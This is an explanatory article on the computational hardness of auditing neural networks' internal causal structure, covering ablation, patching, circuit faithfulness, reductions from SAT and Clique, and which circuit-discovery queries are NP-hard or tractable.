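# Computational hardness limits on auditing the causal structure inside large AI systems

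## What is an audit of a model's internal causes, and what does it mean for one to be computationally hard?

An audit of a neural network's internal causes is an attempt to establish which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. The auditor compares inputs with outputs, as in a purely behavioural audit, but also changes values inside the network and records the effect on the output. The auditor wants to know which parts are sufficient for the behaviour, which are necessary, and whether an explanation that fits the tested inputs also fits untested ones. Research on these questions in trained networks is called mechanistic interpretability.

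Doctors and economists who ask causal questions usually lack information, because they cannot observe or manipulate many of the relevant quantities. An auditor who has a network's weights does not have this problem. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that in one obvious sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning model, and that researchers can measure and manipulate its units "with perfect precision and accuracy". The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to work out answers from those facts. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require (Loui and Regan, 2012), gives a way to state how much computation a question demands and whether any cleverer method could avoid it.

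### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of others. To work out what happens when a variable is forced to a chosen value, one replaces its rule with that value, leaves every other rule alone, and recomputes. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention this way.

A neural network fits the definition directly, because its units are the variables and its weights fix the rules. In the simplest kind, the multi-layer perceptron, the units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

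Take a network with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

y = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

The network has only eight possible inputs, so a table can list its output for every one. The last two columns give the output when an auditor forces one hidden unit to zero.

| x₁x₂x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₁ forced to 0 | y with h₂ forced to 0 |
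|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Questions about frequencies also require a probability distribution over inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the network and its input distribution together as the causal model, and defines a causal query as any well-defined quantity about the pair. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the output here equals 1 half the time. Forcing h₂ to 0 raises that rate to three quarters, and forcing it to 1 lowers the rate to zero.

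### Ablation, patching and circuits

Forcing a unit to an uninformative value is called ablation, by analogy with lesion studies in neuroscience. On input 100, ablating h₂ to zero flips the output from 0 to 1, so h₂ is necessary there for the output to be 0. Geiger and colleagues list other values in common use: the unit's average over a set of inputs, its ordinary value plus random noise, or its value on a different input. The choice can change the result. The average of h₂ over the eight inputs is 1/4, and setting h₂ to that value on input 100 gives an output of 3/4, which the intact network never produces.

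Patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same network. On input 010 the output is 1. If we copy in the value that h₂ had on input 100, the output drops to 0, so the difference in h₂ alone is enough to produce the difference in output between the two inputs. Every patched value is one that the unit takes on some input, so patching avoids the objection that zero is arbitrary. But the network as a whole can still end up in an unrealistic state. If we copy the same value of h₂ into a run on 000, both hidden units equal 1, which no input can produce because h₁ fires only when x₁ is 0 and h₂ only when x₁ is 1.

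A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that someone proposes as the part responsible for a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the subset contain a path from inputs to outputs, whereas *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word only for a subset that can recreate the model's whole input-output behaviour by itself. The looser definition is more useful to an auditor, who needs a word for candidates that may turn out to be wrong.

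A circuit is faithful over a stated set of inputs if it behaves as the full network does on those inputs. If a circuit keeps h₂ and drops h₁, its outputs, shown in the column for h₁ forced to zero, match the full network's on six of the eight inputs and differ on 000 and 001. Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and network disagree, which is 25% here. But an auditor whose test set leaves out 000 and 001 would measure an error of zero.

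Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call coverage local when it concerns a finite set of known inputs and global when it concerns all possible inputs. In the small network, the circuit with only h₁ and the circuit with only h₂ both give the right output on input 010, so either is faithful locally. Neither is faithful globally, and the smallest globally faithful circuit has both hidden units. An auditor often doesn't need perfect agreement, and Geiger and colleagues argue that faithfulness should come in degrees, with the measure of similarity and the range of interventions chosen to suit the use. They add that for some inputs safety may require an explanation with no errors.

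An auditor who has found the right parts still has to work out what they compute. The small network outputs x₂ if x₁ is 0 and x₃ otherwise. An auditor might therefore guess that the hidden layer stores x₁ and uses it to choose between the other two inputs. That guess predicts all eight outputs correctly but is wrong about the mechanism. Inputs 010 and 101 produce the same hidden values, (0, 0), although x₁ differs between them, so the hidden layer does not always record x₁. Each hidden unit instead fires when one particular condition for a positive output is broken, and the output unit fires when neither hidden unit does.

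This second account still matches the network under intervention. If we declare the first condition "broken" in the account and force h₁ to 1 in the network, both give 0 on every input. A causal abstraction is a mapping under which a simple causal model and a network respond in matching ways to matching interventions. It is the strictest common standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm rather than merely matching its outputs.

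### How a logic formula becomes a network

The two conditions come from a formula of propositional logic:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause is true. Unit h₁ fires when the first clause is false, and h₂ fires when the second is false. The same construction turns any formula into a network, and nearly all complexity-theory results about auditing start from this fact.

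*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build logical operations from ReLU units. A unit with weight −1 and bias 1 computes "not", since ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A unit that adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1 computes "and", because the result is above zero only when all n inputs are 1. "Or" needs no unit of its own, because "a or b" is the same as "not (not a and not b)". Extra units copy values forward so that each connection runs from one layer to the next, and missing connections get weight zero. At the end, a threshold turns the output into a yes or no. The network above is a shortened version, with the "not" units folded into their neighbours' weights. For instance, "not x₁ and not x₂" is ReLU((1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) − 1), which simplifies to h₁.

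The construction is fast and yields a network not much bigger than the formula, so questions about formulas can be translated into questions about networks with little extra computation. The output fires on some input exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is known as satisfiability, or SAT, and counting how many exist, which equals the number of inputs on which the output fires, is known as #SAT. In the running example, the output fires on four inputs, so the formula is satisfiable.

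### The cost of trying everything

One way to find the smallest faithful circuit is to test every subset of hidden units on every input. The small network has four subsets and eight inputs, so this takes 32 runs. The method always works, but it quickly becomes impractical as networks grow because each added hidden unit doubles the number of subsets.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units and the auditor suspects that 10 of them suffice for a behaviour on one input. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 units from 1,000, so a computer that checks a billion choices a second would need about 8 million years to check them all. A million such computers would need about 8 years, but if the circuit has 14 units instead of 10, the number of choices grows by a factor of about 40 million, which more than cancels the gain. Global coverage requires far more checks, because the auditor must test each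 candidate on every input, and a network with 300 binary input variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs.

Méloux and colleagues ran into this on very small networks. In one with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is), they tested every circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. When they let the hidden layers grow to at most five units, they had to restrict the search to circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. A network with two inputs, five units in each hidden layer and one output has 40 connections, which have about a trillion subsets.

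Whether a problem is hard depends on whether there is a shortcut to checking every candidate, not just on how many candidates there are. A list of a thousand names has far more than 10²³ possible orderings, but a computer can sort it almost instantly without examining more than a tiny fraction of them.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory roughly counts a problem as feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class of these problems is called P. At a billion steps a second, n³ steps take one second when n = 1,000, while 2ⁿ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. Running a network on one input takes time roughly proportional to its number of weights, so an auditor can test any single intervention quickly, but finding the right intervention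 to test can take much longer.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but which you can check at a glance once it is assembled. SAT has this property, because if someone claims that the example network fires on 010, we can check by running it once on that input. Finding a small circuit that is faithful on a single input also has this property, because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on that input.

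Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether NP contains any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the view that it does as a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

Researchers compare how hard problems are using reductions. A reduction is a fast procedure that rewrites any instance of problem A as an instance of problem B with the same answer. If one exists, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The recipe for turning a formula into a network is a reduction from SAT to the question of whether any input makes a network's output fire.

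Barceló and colleagues use a longer chain of reductions to study a different question, whether flipping at most k features of an input that a network rejects can make the network accept it. They start from Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing at most k nodes in a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. Each node becomes a variable, and each edge becomes a clause that is true when at least one of its two nodes is set to 1. They then turn the formula into a network and start from the input of all zeros. In a graph where a joins b and b joins c, the formula is (a or b) and (b or c). Flipping b alone makes the network accept, and b alone covers both edges. The smallest number of flips always equals the size of the smallest cover, so a fast method for finding minimal changes to a network's input would also solve Vertex Cover fast.

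A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT and Vertex Cover are both NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

### Questions harder than NP

Checking that a circuit is faithful on every input differs from SAT because the answer with a quickly checkable proof is "no" rather than "yes". A single input on which the circuit is unfaithful refutes the claim, and anybody can check that input quickly, but there is no obvious short proof that no such input exists. Problems in which a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof form the class coNP.

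An auditor can also ask whether any small circuit is faithful on every input. This combines a search over circuits with a check over all inputs. Problems of this form, which ask whether some choice works against every possibility, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. In the running network, no single hidden unit suffices globally. Showing this takes a separate counterexample for each candidate, 000 against keeping only h₂ and 100 against keeping only h₁. A "yes" is also hard to verify in general, because an auditor who is given the right circuit must still check it over all inputs. Barceló and colleagues define the class as the problems that would fall into NP if an algorithm could get answers to NP questions instantly. Complexity theorists strongly believe that the class is larger than NP, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small globally faithful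 circuit is one of the hardest problems in it.

Counting problems have their own class, #P, which contains #SAT. Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, because the count also answers that question, and it can be much harder. Each clause in the running formula has two variables. A fast algorithm can decide whether formulas of that type are satisfiable, but counting their solutions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

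### When a hard problem has an easier version

NP-hardness describes difficulty in terms of an instance's total size, while parameterized complexity separates one quantity, the parameter, from the rest. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with Vertex Cover and with Clique, the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Both are NP-complete, but an algorithm solves Vertex Cover in about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph, where k is the size of the cover. For k = 10 the first factor is 1,024, and a graph with thousands of nodes takes a fraction of a second. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time grows explosively only in the parameter, and the power of the input size stays fixed as the parameter grows.

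No one knows such an algorithm for Clique, where trying every group of 10 nodes among 1,000 again means 2.6 × 10²³ choices. Problems at least as hard as Clique in this sense are called W[1]-hard, and researchers believe that none of them is fixed-parameter tractable. For auditors, this affects whether keeping a network shallow is enough to keep a circuit question manageable. It is enough if the question is fixed-parameter tractable in the network's depth, but not if it is W[1]-hard in depth.

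The auditor can also accept an approximate answer. An additive approximation to the smallest circuit might have at most five extra units, and a multiplicative one might be at most 10% larger. Adolfi and colleagues also consider three probabilistic relaxations, in which an algorithm may be wrong on a small number of instances, wrong with small probability, or always right but occasionally slow. Some NP-hard problems become easy when the requirements are relaxed in these ways, but others, such as counting the inputs on which a network fires, remain hard. An algorithm that always came within 10% of the true count would return zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would solve SAT.

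### What a hardness theorem covers

Hardness theorems describe the worst case, the hardest instance at each size. If a circuit question is NP-hard, then unless P equals NP, no algorithm answers it correctly in polynomial time for every network in the class. This does not show that any particular model is hard to audit. The network in the running example belongs to a class with hard members, but it can be audited with a table of eight rows. A single network can't be hard in this sense, because one question about one network has one answer, and a program that just prints that answer is fast. The theorems matter when someone wants one method that works on any network in the class.

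How much the worst case matters also depends on which instances are hard. The proofs construct hard instances from formulas and graphs, without training the networks. Average difficulty over realistic instances would be more informative, but estimating it requires a good description of which networks and questions arise in practice, and no one has that for trained models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* reports the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Adolfi and colleagues similarly defend worst-case analysis as a way to find out what auditors can do without extra assumptions. They acknowledge that trained networks may have internal structure that makes circuit questions easier, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests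 otherwise.

If a theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every network in a class, the algorithm works on any model in that class that an auditor needs to examine. But a hardness theorem about the same class does not establish whether a particular model is hard to audit, so the auditor has to find out by trying.

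## Which questions about circuits are provably hard, and which are easy?

The first hardness results for circuits concerned animal brains. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, considered an experimenter who can record from, stimulate and silence any neurons in an animal and wants to know how they produce one behaviour. Ramaswamy posed six questions, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that can sustain the behaviour alone, and showed that each is at least as hard as a known NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no efficient procedure can answer any of them in every case with a polynomial number of experiments. Ramaswamy also concludes that the number of experiments must be exponential, but this does not follow from P differing from NP.

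In practice an animal's lifespan sets a much lower limit. In most species, an animal has more neurons than there are seconds in its life, so an experimenter running one experiment a second for the animal's whole life would still not test every neuron once. An auditor can run an artificial network far more often than that, and can start from exactly the same state each time.

A year later, Barceló and colleagues studied artificial networks, but they asked which input features account for a decision, not which internal units do. Adolfi and colleagues then did the first systematic study of questions about internal units, for ReLU multi-layer perceptrons. They found that most of these questions are hard, and the easy ones give the auditor noticeably weaker answers.

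### The queries

A small network can illustrate all of them. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, five units that copy the input, five units that each combine two of the copies, and an output:

a = b = c = d = e = x

ab = ReLU(a + b − 1), and likewise for ac, bc, cd and de

y = 1 if ab + ac + bc + cd + de − 2 > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each pair unit is active only if both of its copies are, and the output is 1 only if at least three pair units are active. On input 1 all five pair units are active, so the output is 1, while on input 0 nothing is active and the output is 0. The network has twelve units, including the input and output.

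In a sufficient-circuit query, the auditor looks for a set of at most u units that still gives the network's output when every other unit is removed. The circuit must include the input and output units, and it keeps all connections between its members. On input 1, the units a, b, c, ab, ac and bc, plus the input and output, form a sufficient circuit of eight units because three pair units are still active.

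In an ablation query, the auditor looks for at most u units whose removal changes the output of the whole network. Removing c is enough here because it switches off ac, bc and cd, leaving only two active pair units. No other hidden unit has this effect alone. A clamping query is the same except that the auditor sets the chosen units to a fixed value instead of removing them. For instance, clamping a, b and c to 1 on input 0 turns the output on.

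A patching query specifies a target input, whose output is the target output, and a set of other inputs. The auditor looks for at most k internal units whose values, when copied from the run on the target input into the run on each of the other inputs, always produce the target output. For example, copying the values of units a, b and c from the run on input 1 into the run on input 0 produces the target output.

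A necessary circuit is a set of units that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. In the small network, c is necessary by itself, because without it at most two pair units can be active. Unit a is not necessary, since b, c, d, e, bc, cd and de turn the output on without it. Removing a necessary circuit always breaks the behaviour, but a circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour isn't always necessary. Suppose a unit p would switch an output off, and another unit q keeps p at zero. Removing q lets p switch the output off, so q is a valid answer to an ablation query. But a circuit that lacks both p and q still works, so q is not necessary.

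In a robustness query, the auditor names a set H of units and a number k, and asks whether the output stays the same when any k or fewer units in H are removed. If H consists of a, b, d and e, removing any one of them doesn't change the output on input 1, but removing both a and b does, leaving only cd and de active.

The remaining query is a search for concept-selective units, which neuroscientists call gnostic or "grandmother" neurons. Given one set of inputs that contain a concept and another set that don't, the auditor looks for at least k units whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. If the concept is x = 1, all ten hidden units of the small network qualify, including e, which the auditor can remove without changing the output.

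### The results

The table gives the findings of Adolfi and colleagues. "Open" marks a case they left unsettled, and a dash marks one where the question doesn't arise. The class Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, just as coNP contains the complements of those in NP. An entry such as "NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" gives lower and upper bounds on the difficulty, but the exact level is unknown.

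| Query | Given inputs (local) | All inputs (global) | Approximating the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, bounded size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | ruled out for the schemes studied |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | open |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, any size | open | open | – |
| Number of sufficient circuits, bounded size | #P-complete | #P-hard | – |
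| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | ruled out for the schemes studied |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | ruled out for the schemes studied |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | ruled out for the schemes studied |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | ruled out for the schemes studied |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | open |
| Robustness, few units in H | fixed-parameter tractable | open, but fixed-parameter tractable if there are also few input units | – |
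| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, any size | polynomial time | open | – |
| Quasi-minimal patching, any size | polynomial time | open | – |
| Concept-selective units | polynomial time | open | – |

Each hard query involves choosing among many combinations of units. For ablation, clamping and patching on given inputs, the auditor can check a proposed combination by running the network, so the only difficulty is finding it. For necessary circuits, checking is also difficult, because the proposed set must overlap every sufficient circuit, and there can be exponentially many.

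### How a circuit finder would solve Clique

The small network comes from a graph with nodes a, b, c, d and e and edges ab, ac, bc, cd and de. Finding a sufficient circuit of at most eight units in the network is the same problem as finding a clique of three nodes in the graph, meaning three nodes that are all joined to one another. Adolfi and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that the local sufficient-circuit query is NP-hard.

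Their recipe works for any graph and any clique size k. It creates one input unit, one unit per node that copies the input, and one unit per edge that is active only when the units for both its ends are. A clique of k nodes contains k(k − 1)/2 edges, so the output unit gets a bias that makes it fire when at least that many edge units are active. The input is 1, and the size limit for the circuit is

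k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2,

which allows for the edges and nodes of one clique plus the input and output units. For k = 3 this gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. (A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges has no such clique, so the procedure can answer "no" without building anything.)

If the graph has a clique of k nodes, the auditor can keep the units for the clique's nodes and edges and drop the rest. Exactly k(k − 1)/2 edge units are then active, so the output still fires and the circuit meets the size limit.

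The proof also has to show that every circuit within the limit comes from a clique. The full network outputs 1 on input 1, so the circuit must too, which takes at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge units. Each active edge unit needs the node units for both its ends. A set of m nodes has at most m(m − 1)/2 edges among them, so k(k − 1)/2 edges must touch at least k nodes. These minimum numbers of edge and node units use up the whole size limit. The circuit therefore contains exactly k node units, with an edge between every pair, which is a clique. In the small network, an auditor could keep bc, cd and de instead of a triangle. The output would still be 1, but these edges touch four nodes, so the circuit would have nine units, which is over the limit.

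Since the construction takes polynomial time and the network has only two more units than the graph has nodes and edges combined, a polynomial-time circuit finder would give a polynomial-time algorithm for Clique. The query is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

The proof also shows that counting circuits is hard. Each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one circuit within the limit, so an algorithm that counted the circuits would also count the cliques, which is #P-hard. Auditors might want this count because it indicates how likely a heuristic search is to find a good circuit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that when a network has many sufficient circuits, one is easier to find, but the others are rival explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network.

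The proofs for the other queries use different constructions. For ablation, another unit initially suppresses each node's unit, and the auditor has to remove the suppressors of a whole clique to turn the output on. For patching, Adolfi and colleagues start from Dominating Set, the problem of choosing at most k nodes so that every other node is next to a chosen one. Necessary circuits correspond to Hitting Set, the problem of choosing at most k items that include at least one from every set in a list.

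### Why shallow networks and small circuits don't help

The Clique construction shows that these queries remain hard for sufficient circuits even when the network has few layers and the auditor only wants a small circuit. The network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph is. The circuit's size depends only on the clique size k, so a clique of ten nodes always corresponds to a circuit of 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 units.

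A fixed-parameter algorithm for the sufficient-circuit query, with the network's depth and the circuit's size as parameters, would therefore also give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique with parameter k, so the query is W[1]-hard in those two quantities. Adolfi and colleagues show that the query remains hard in this sense even when twelve quantities are small at once, including the network's depth, largest weight and largest bias, and the circuit's depth, width and total size.

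The width of the given network is not among the twelve, because the construction needs one layer with a unit for every node. If depth and width are both small, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but only trivially, because the whole network is then small and the algorithm in the proof tries every subset of its units.

The other bounded-size queries, including robustness and counting, stay hard in the same way when the network is shallow, although which other quantities can also be small varies by query. Patching is W[2]-hard, which is at least as strong a form of hardness. Clamping is hard even in a network with a single hidden layer. So is finding a small set of input features whose values fix the decision regardless of the other features, one of the input-level questions that Barceló and colleagues had studied.

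### Why covering every input is harder

Because the local sufficient-circuit query is NP-complete, an auditor can translate it into a SAT problem and give it to an existing SAT solver. The global query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it has no efficient translation into SAT unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

To prove this, Adolfi and colleagues start from formulas that list cases, at least one of which holds under every assignment. In "x₁, or not x₁, or x₂", for example, the first two cases cover every assignment, so the formula doesn't need the third. If each case combines three conditions, deciding whether some k of the cases still cover every assignment is one of the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. They turn such a formula into a network that outputs 1 on every input and has two units for each case. They add one more unit that forces any globally sufficient circuit to keep all the units representing the variables. The auditor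 can then shrink the circuit only by dropping cases, so a small enough circuit exists exactly when k cases cover every assignment.

Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not elsewhere. Such failures could happen without the gap, but the gap suggests that auditors cannot expect an efficient general method for turning a locally faithful circuit into a globally faithful one of similar size. Adolfi and colleagues only conjecture a similar gap for ablation, clamping and patching.

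*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) compares how many input features determine a trained digit classifier's predictions on tested inputs and on all possible inputs. The classifier is a decision tree that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, eleven blocks are enough to determine every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, the smallest sufficient set has fifteen blocks. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that shows why the classifier needs it. The tree's structure made it possible to find the smallest set for all possible inputs without checking each one.

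Simas studied which inputs, rather than internal units, a system needs, but the same two sources of difficulty appear. When every combination of input values can occur, there is only one minimal sufficient set of inputs, so the auditor doesn't have to choose. Even then, proving that a single input is dispensable is coNP-complete if a compact circuit defines the system. When some combinations cannot occur, there may be several minimal sets. The auditor then has to choose a set as well as check it, and the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

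### Settling for an approximate answer

An auditor might accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues show that, unless P equals NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot find sufficient circuits whose size is within an arbitrarily small percentage of the minimum.

This also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm with a fixed additive error. An algorithm that always came within five units of the smallest circuit would be within 1% whenever that circuit had at least 500 units. For smaller circuits, exhaustive search also takes polynomial time, though with an exponent of around 500. Together the two methods would always get within 1%, and the same argument works for any other percentage. The theorem still allows a cruder guarantee, such as finding a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

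The hardness results for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits are stronger. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible, even a multiple of a thousand. For necessary circuits this holds unless P equals NP, and for the other three it holds unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out the three probabilistic relaxations for all the hard queries. They only sketch the proof, which relies on earlier general results and several further conjectures. Their summary leaves the approximation of robustness open, although their appendix rules out any fixed additive error for robustness too.

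### Queries with fast algorithms

Concept-selective units are easy to find because the auditor can judge each unit separately. They run the network once on each input, record all the activations and keep the units that pass the threshold test. To test whether these units also have a causal effect, they can silence each one in turn and see whether the behaviour changes, which still takes polynomial time. But tests on single units miss effects that appear only when several units are removed together. In the small network, removing a or b alone changes nothing, while removing both turns the output off.

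Checking robustness is feasible when H is small, because the auditor can try every subset. If H has 20 units, there are about a million subsets, and each takes one run per input. With 40 units, there are about a trillion. For the local query, this works however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues make the same claim about the global query in their main text, but their proof also requires the number of input units to be small, because the algorithm tries every possible input. With 20 units in H and 20 binary input units, that takes about a trillion runs.

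The most useful easy query is the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, Adolfi and colleagues' term for an idea similar to one in Ramaswamy's work. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with one identified component, the breaking point, whose removal is known to break it. The other components may or may not be needed.

To find a quasi-minimal circuit, the auditor puts all the units in some order and considers removing them one after another. The behaviour is intact with nothing removed and counts as broken with everything removed, so some step along the order must break it. The auditor tests the circuit at the halfway stage. If the behaviour is intact there, a break must lie in the second half; otherwise, one must lie in the first half. Each further test halves the remaining range until only one step is left. The unit removed at that step is the breaking point, and the circuit just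 before its removal is quasi-minimal.

Suppose the removal order in the small network is a, b, c, d, e, then the five pair units, then the input and output. The output on input 1 is off when the first six units are removed. It is still off when the first three are removed, because de is the only active pair unit. It is on when only a is removed, and off when a and b are both removed. After these four tests, the auditor has a circuit of eleven units, everything except a, and knows that b is a breaking point.

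For a million units, 20 tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Each test is a run of the network, so Adolfi and colleagues estimate the total time at roughly n log n for n units. This query has as many possible subsets as the hard ones, but the method tests only those along one chosen order. The method also works for patching, where the auditor starts with no patched units and adds more until the output switches to the target.

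If some units cancel the effects of others, the behaviour may break and recover several times along the order. The method still finds one of the breaks, though not necessarily the first. A global version would need a different approach, because each test would have to cover all possible inputs.

### What a quasi-minimal circuit leaves out

The eleven-unit circuit contains two useless units, ab and ac, which can be active only when a is. Without them, nine units remain, none of which can be removed, but the smallest sufficient circuit has eight.

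The order of removal strongly affects the result. If the auditor starts with e, d, de and cd, the method returns the eight-unit circuit. If they start with c, it returns the whole network, with c as the breaking point. That answer is correct but explains almost nothing, and the same can happen in a network with a million units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order by a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each unit. A good heuristic may give a much smaller circuit, but the method still guarantees only that the circuit works on the tested inputs and that removing one particular unit breaks it.

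Minimality can mean several things between this and the smallest possible circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four levels with a network of six units that reads two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its output is the "exclusive or" of all six units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ xor x₂

v₆ = 0

Equal units cancel, so the network's output is always x₂. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ also computes x₂, and removing any one of its units breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal, where "local" refers to single removals, not to the range of inputs. But an auditor can remove v₂ and v₃ together, because they cancel. The circuit v₂, v₄ meets a stricter condition, subset-minimality, because removing any group of its units breaks it. It is still twice the size of the smallest circuit,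 v₁ alone.

A stronger guarantee takes more tests. With n units, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in on the order of log n tests, or about 20 for a million units. Finding a locally minimal circuit, by going through the remaining units repeatedly until no single one can be removed, takes up to about n² tests, or about a trillion for a million units. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on small image classifiers, binary search was faster than removing components one at a time but left larger circuits.

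If adding units to a working circuit can never break it, then whenever a group of units can be removed, each member can also be removed alone. A single pass through the n units is therefore enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Adding units never breaks a working circuit in the twelve-unit network on input 1, because all its connections have positive weights, but it can in the "exclusive or" network. Even when it can't, a single pass can end at the nine-unit circuit and miss the eight-unit one.

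The distinction also affects the table's entry for the bounded search for a minimal circuit on given inputs. Adolfi and colleagues list this problem as NP-complete, which requires a fast way to check that a proposed circuit is minimal. Testing the removal of each unit on its own takes only one run per unit. But their formal definition covers the removal of any group of units, and there is no obvious fast way to check every group when units can cancel each other's effects. The proof that the problem is NP-hard doesn't depend on having a fast check.

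Automated circuit-discovery methods typically remove components one at a time, leaving each one out if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. They think this helps explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and fail outside the data used to find them.

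### Which networks and circuits the theorems cover

The theorems treat individual neurons as the units of a circuit. Their definition of a sufficient circuit removes all other neurons by setting them to zero. Auditors often prefer averages or patched values to zeros, and a separate proof establishes hardness for patching.

The global results cover only binary inputs. This restriction matters less for the local results, because Adolfi and colleagues can build the hard networks so that the input does not affect the hidden units. The difficulty comes from choosing among the units, whatever kind of input the network has.

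The restriction to binary outputs may be more important. In the proofs, the circuit's output either matches the network's or doesn't, while an auditor of a language model would usually accept a circuit whose output probabilities are close to the model's. Adolfi and colleagues don't know whether allowing this tolerance would make the queries easier, and suggest it as a subject for future work. They note that allowing continuous values changes the difficulty of some problems but not others. Optimising a linear function under linear constraints takes polynomial time if the variables can be fractions but is NP-hard if they must be 0 or 1, whereas some problems about finding the shortest network of lines between points are NP-hard either way.

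Large language models are transformers, which combine multi-layer perceptrons with attention layers that move information between positions in a text. Adolfi and colleagues claim only that their results are relevant to the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain perceptrons. Many auditors search for circuits made of larger components, such as whole attention heads, and the theorems don't cover those searches. Using larger components reduces the number of candidate circuits, but a model divided into 150 components still has about 10⁴⁵ subsets. The fast method for finding quasi-minimal circuits carries over more easily, because the auditor only needs to be able to run the model with chosen parts removed and check whether the behaviour remains.

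## What does the difficulty of learning causal graphs from data imply for auditors?

All the circuit queries apply to a network whose wiring the auditor can read. A biologist studying which genes regulate which others has no wiring diagram and must infer one from data, a task called causal structure learning or causal discovery. An auditor has the same problem when the variables of interest aren't the network's own units, or when the developer supplies only recorded activations. The problem is hard in general, partly because the learner must work out the order of the variables. An auditor of a neural network usually knows that order already, because the layers run in a fixed sequence.

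### Recovering a graph from independences

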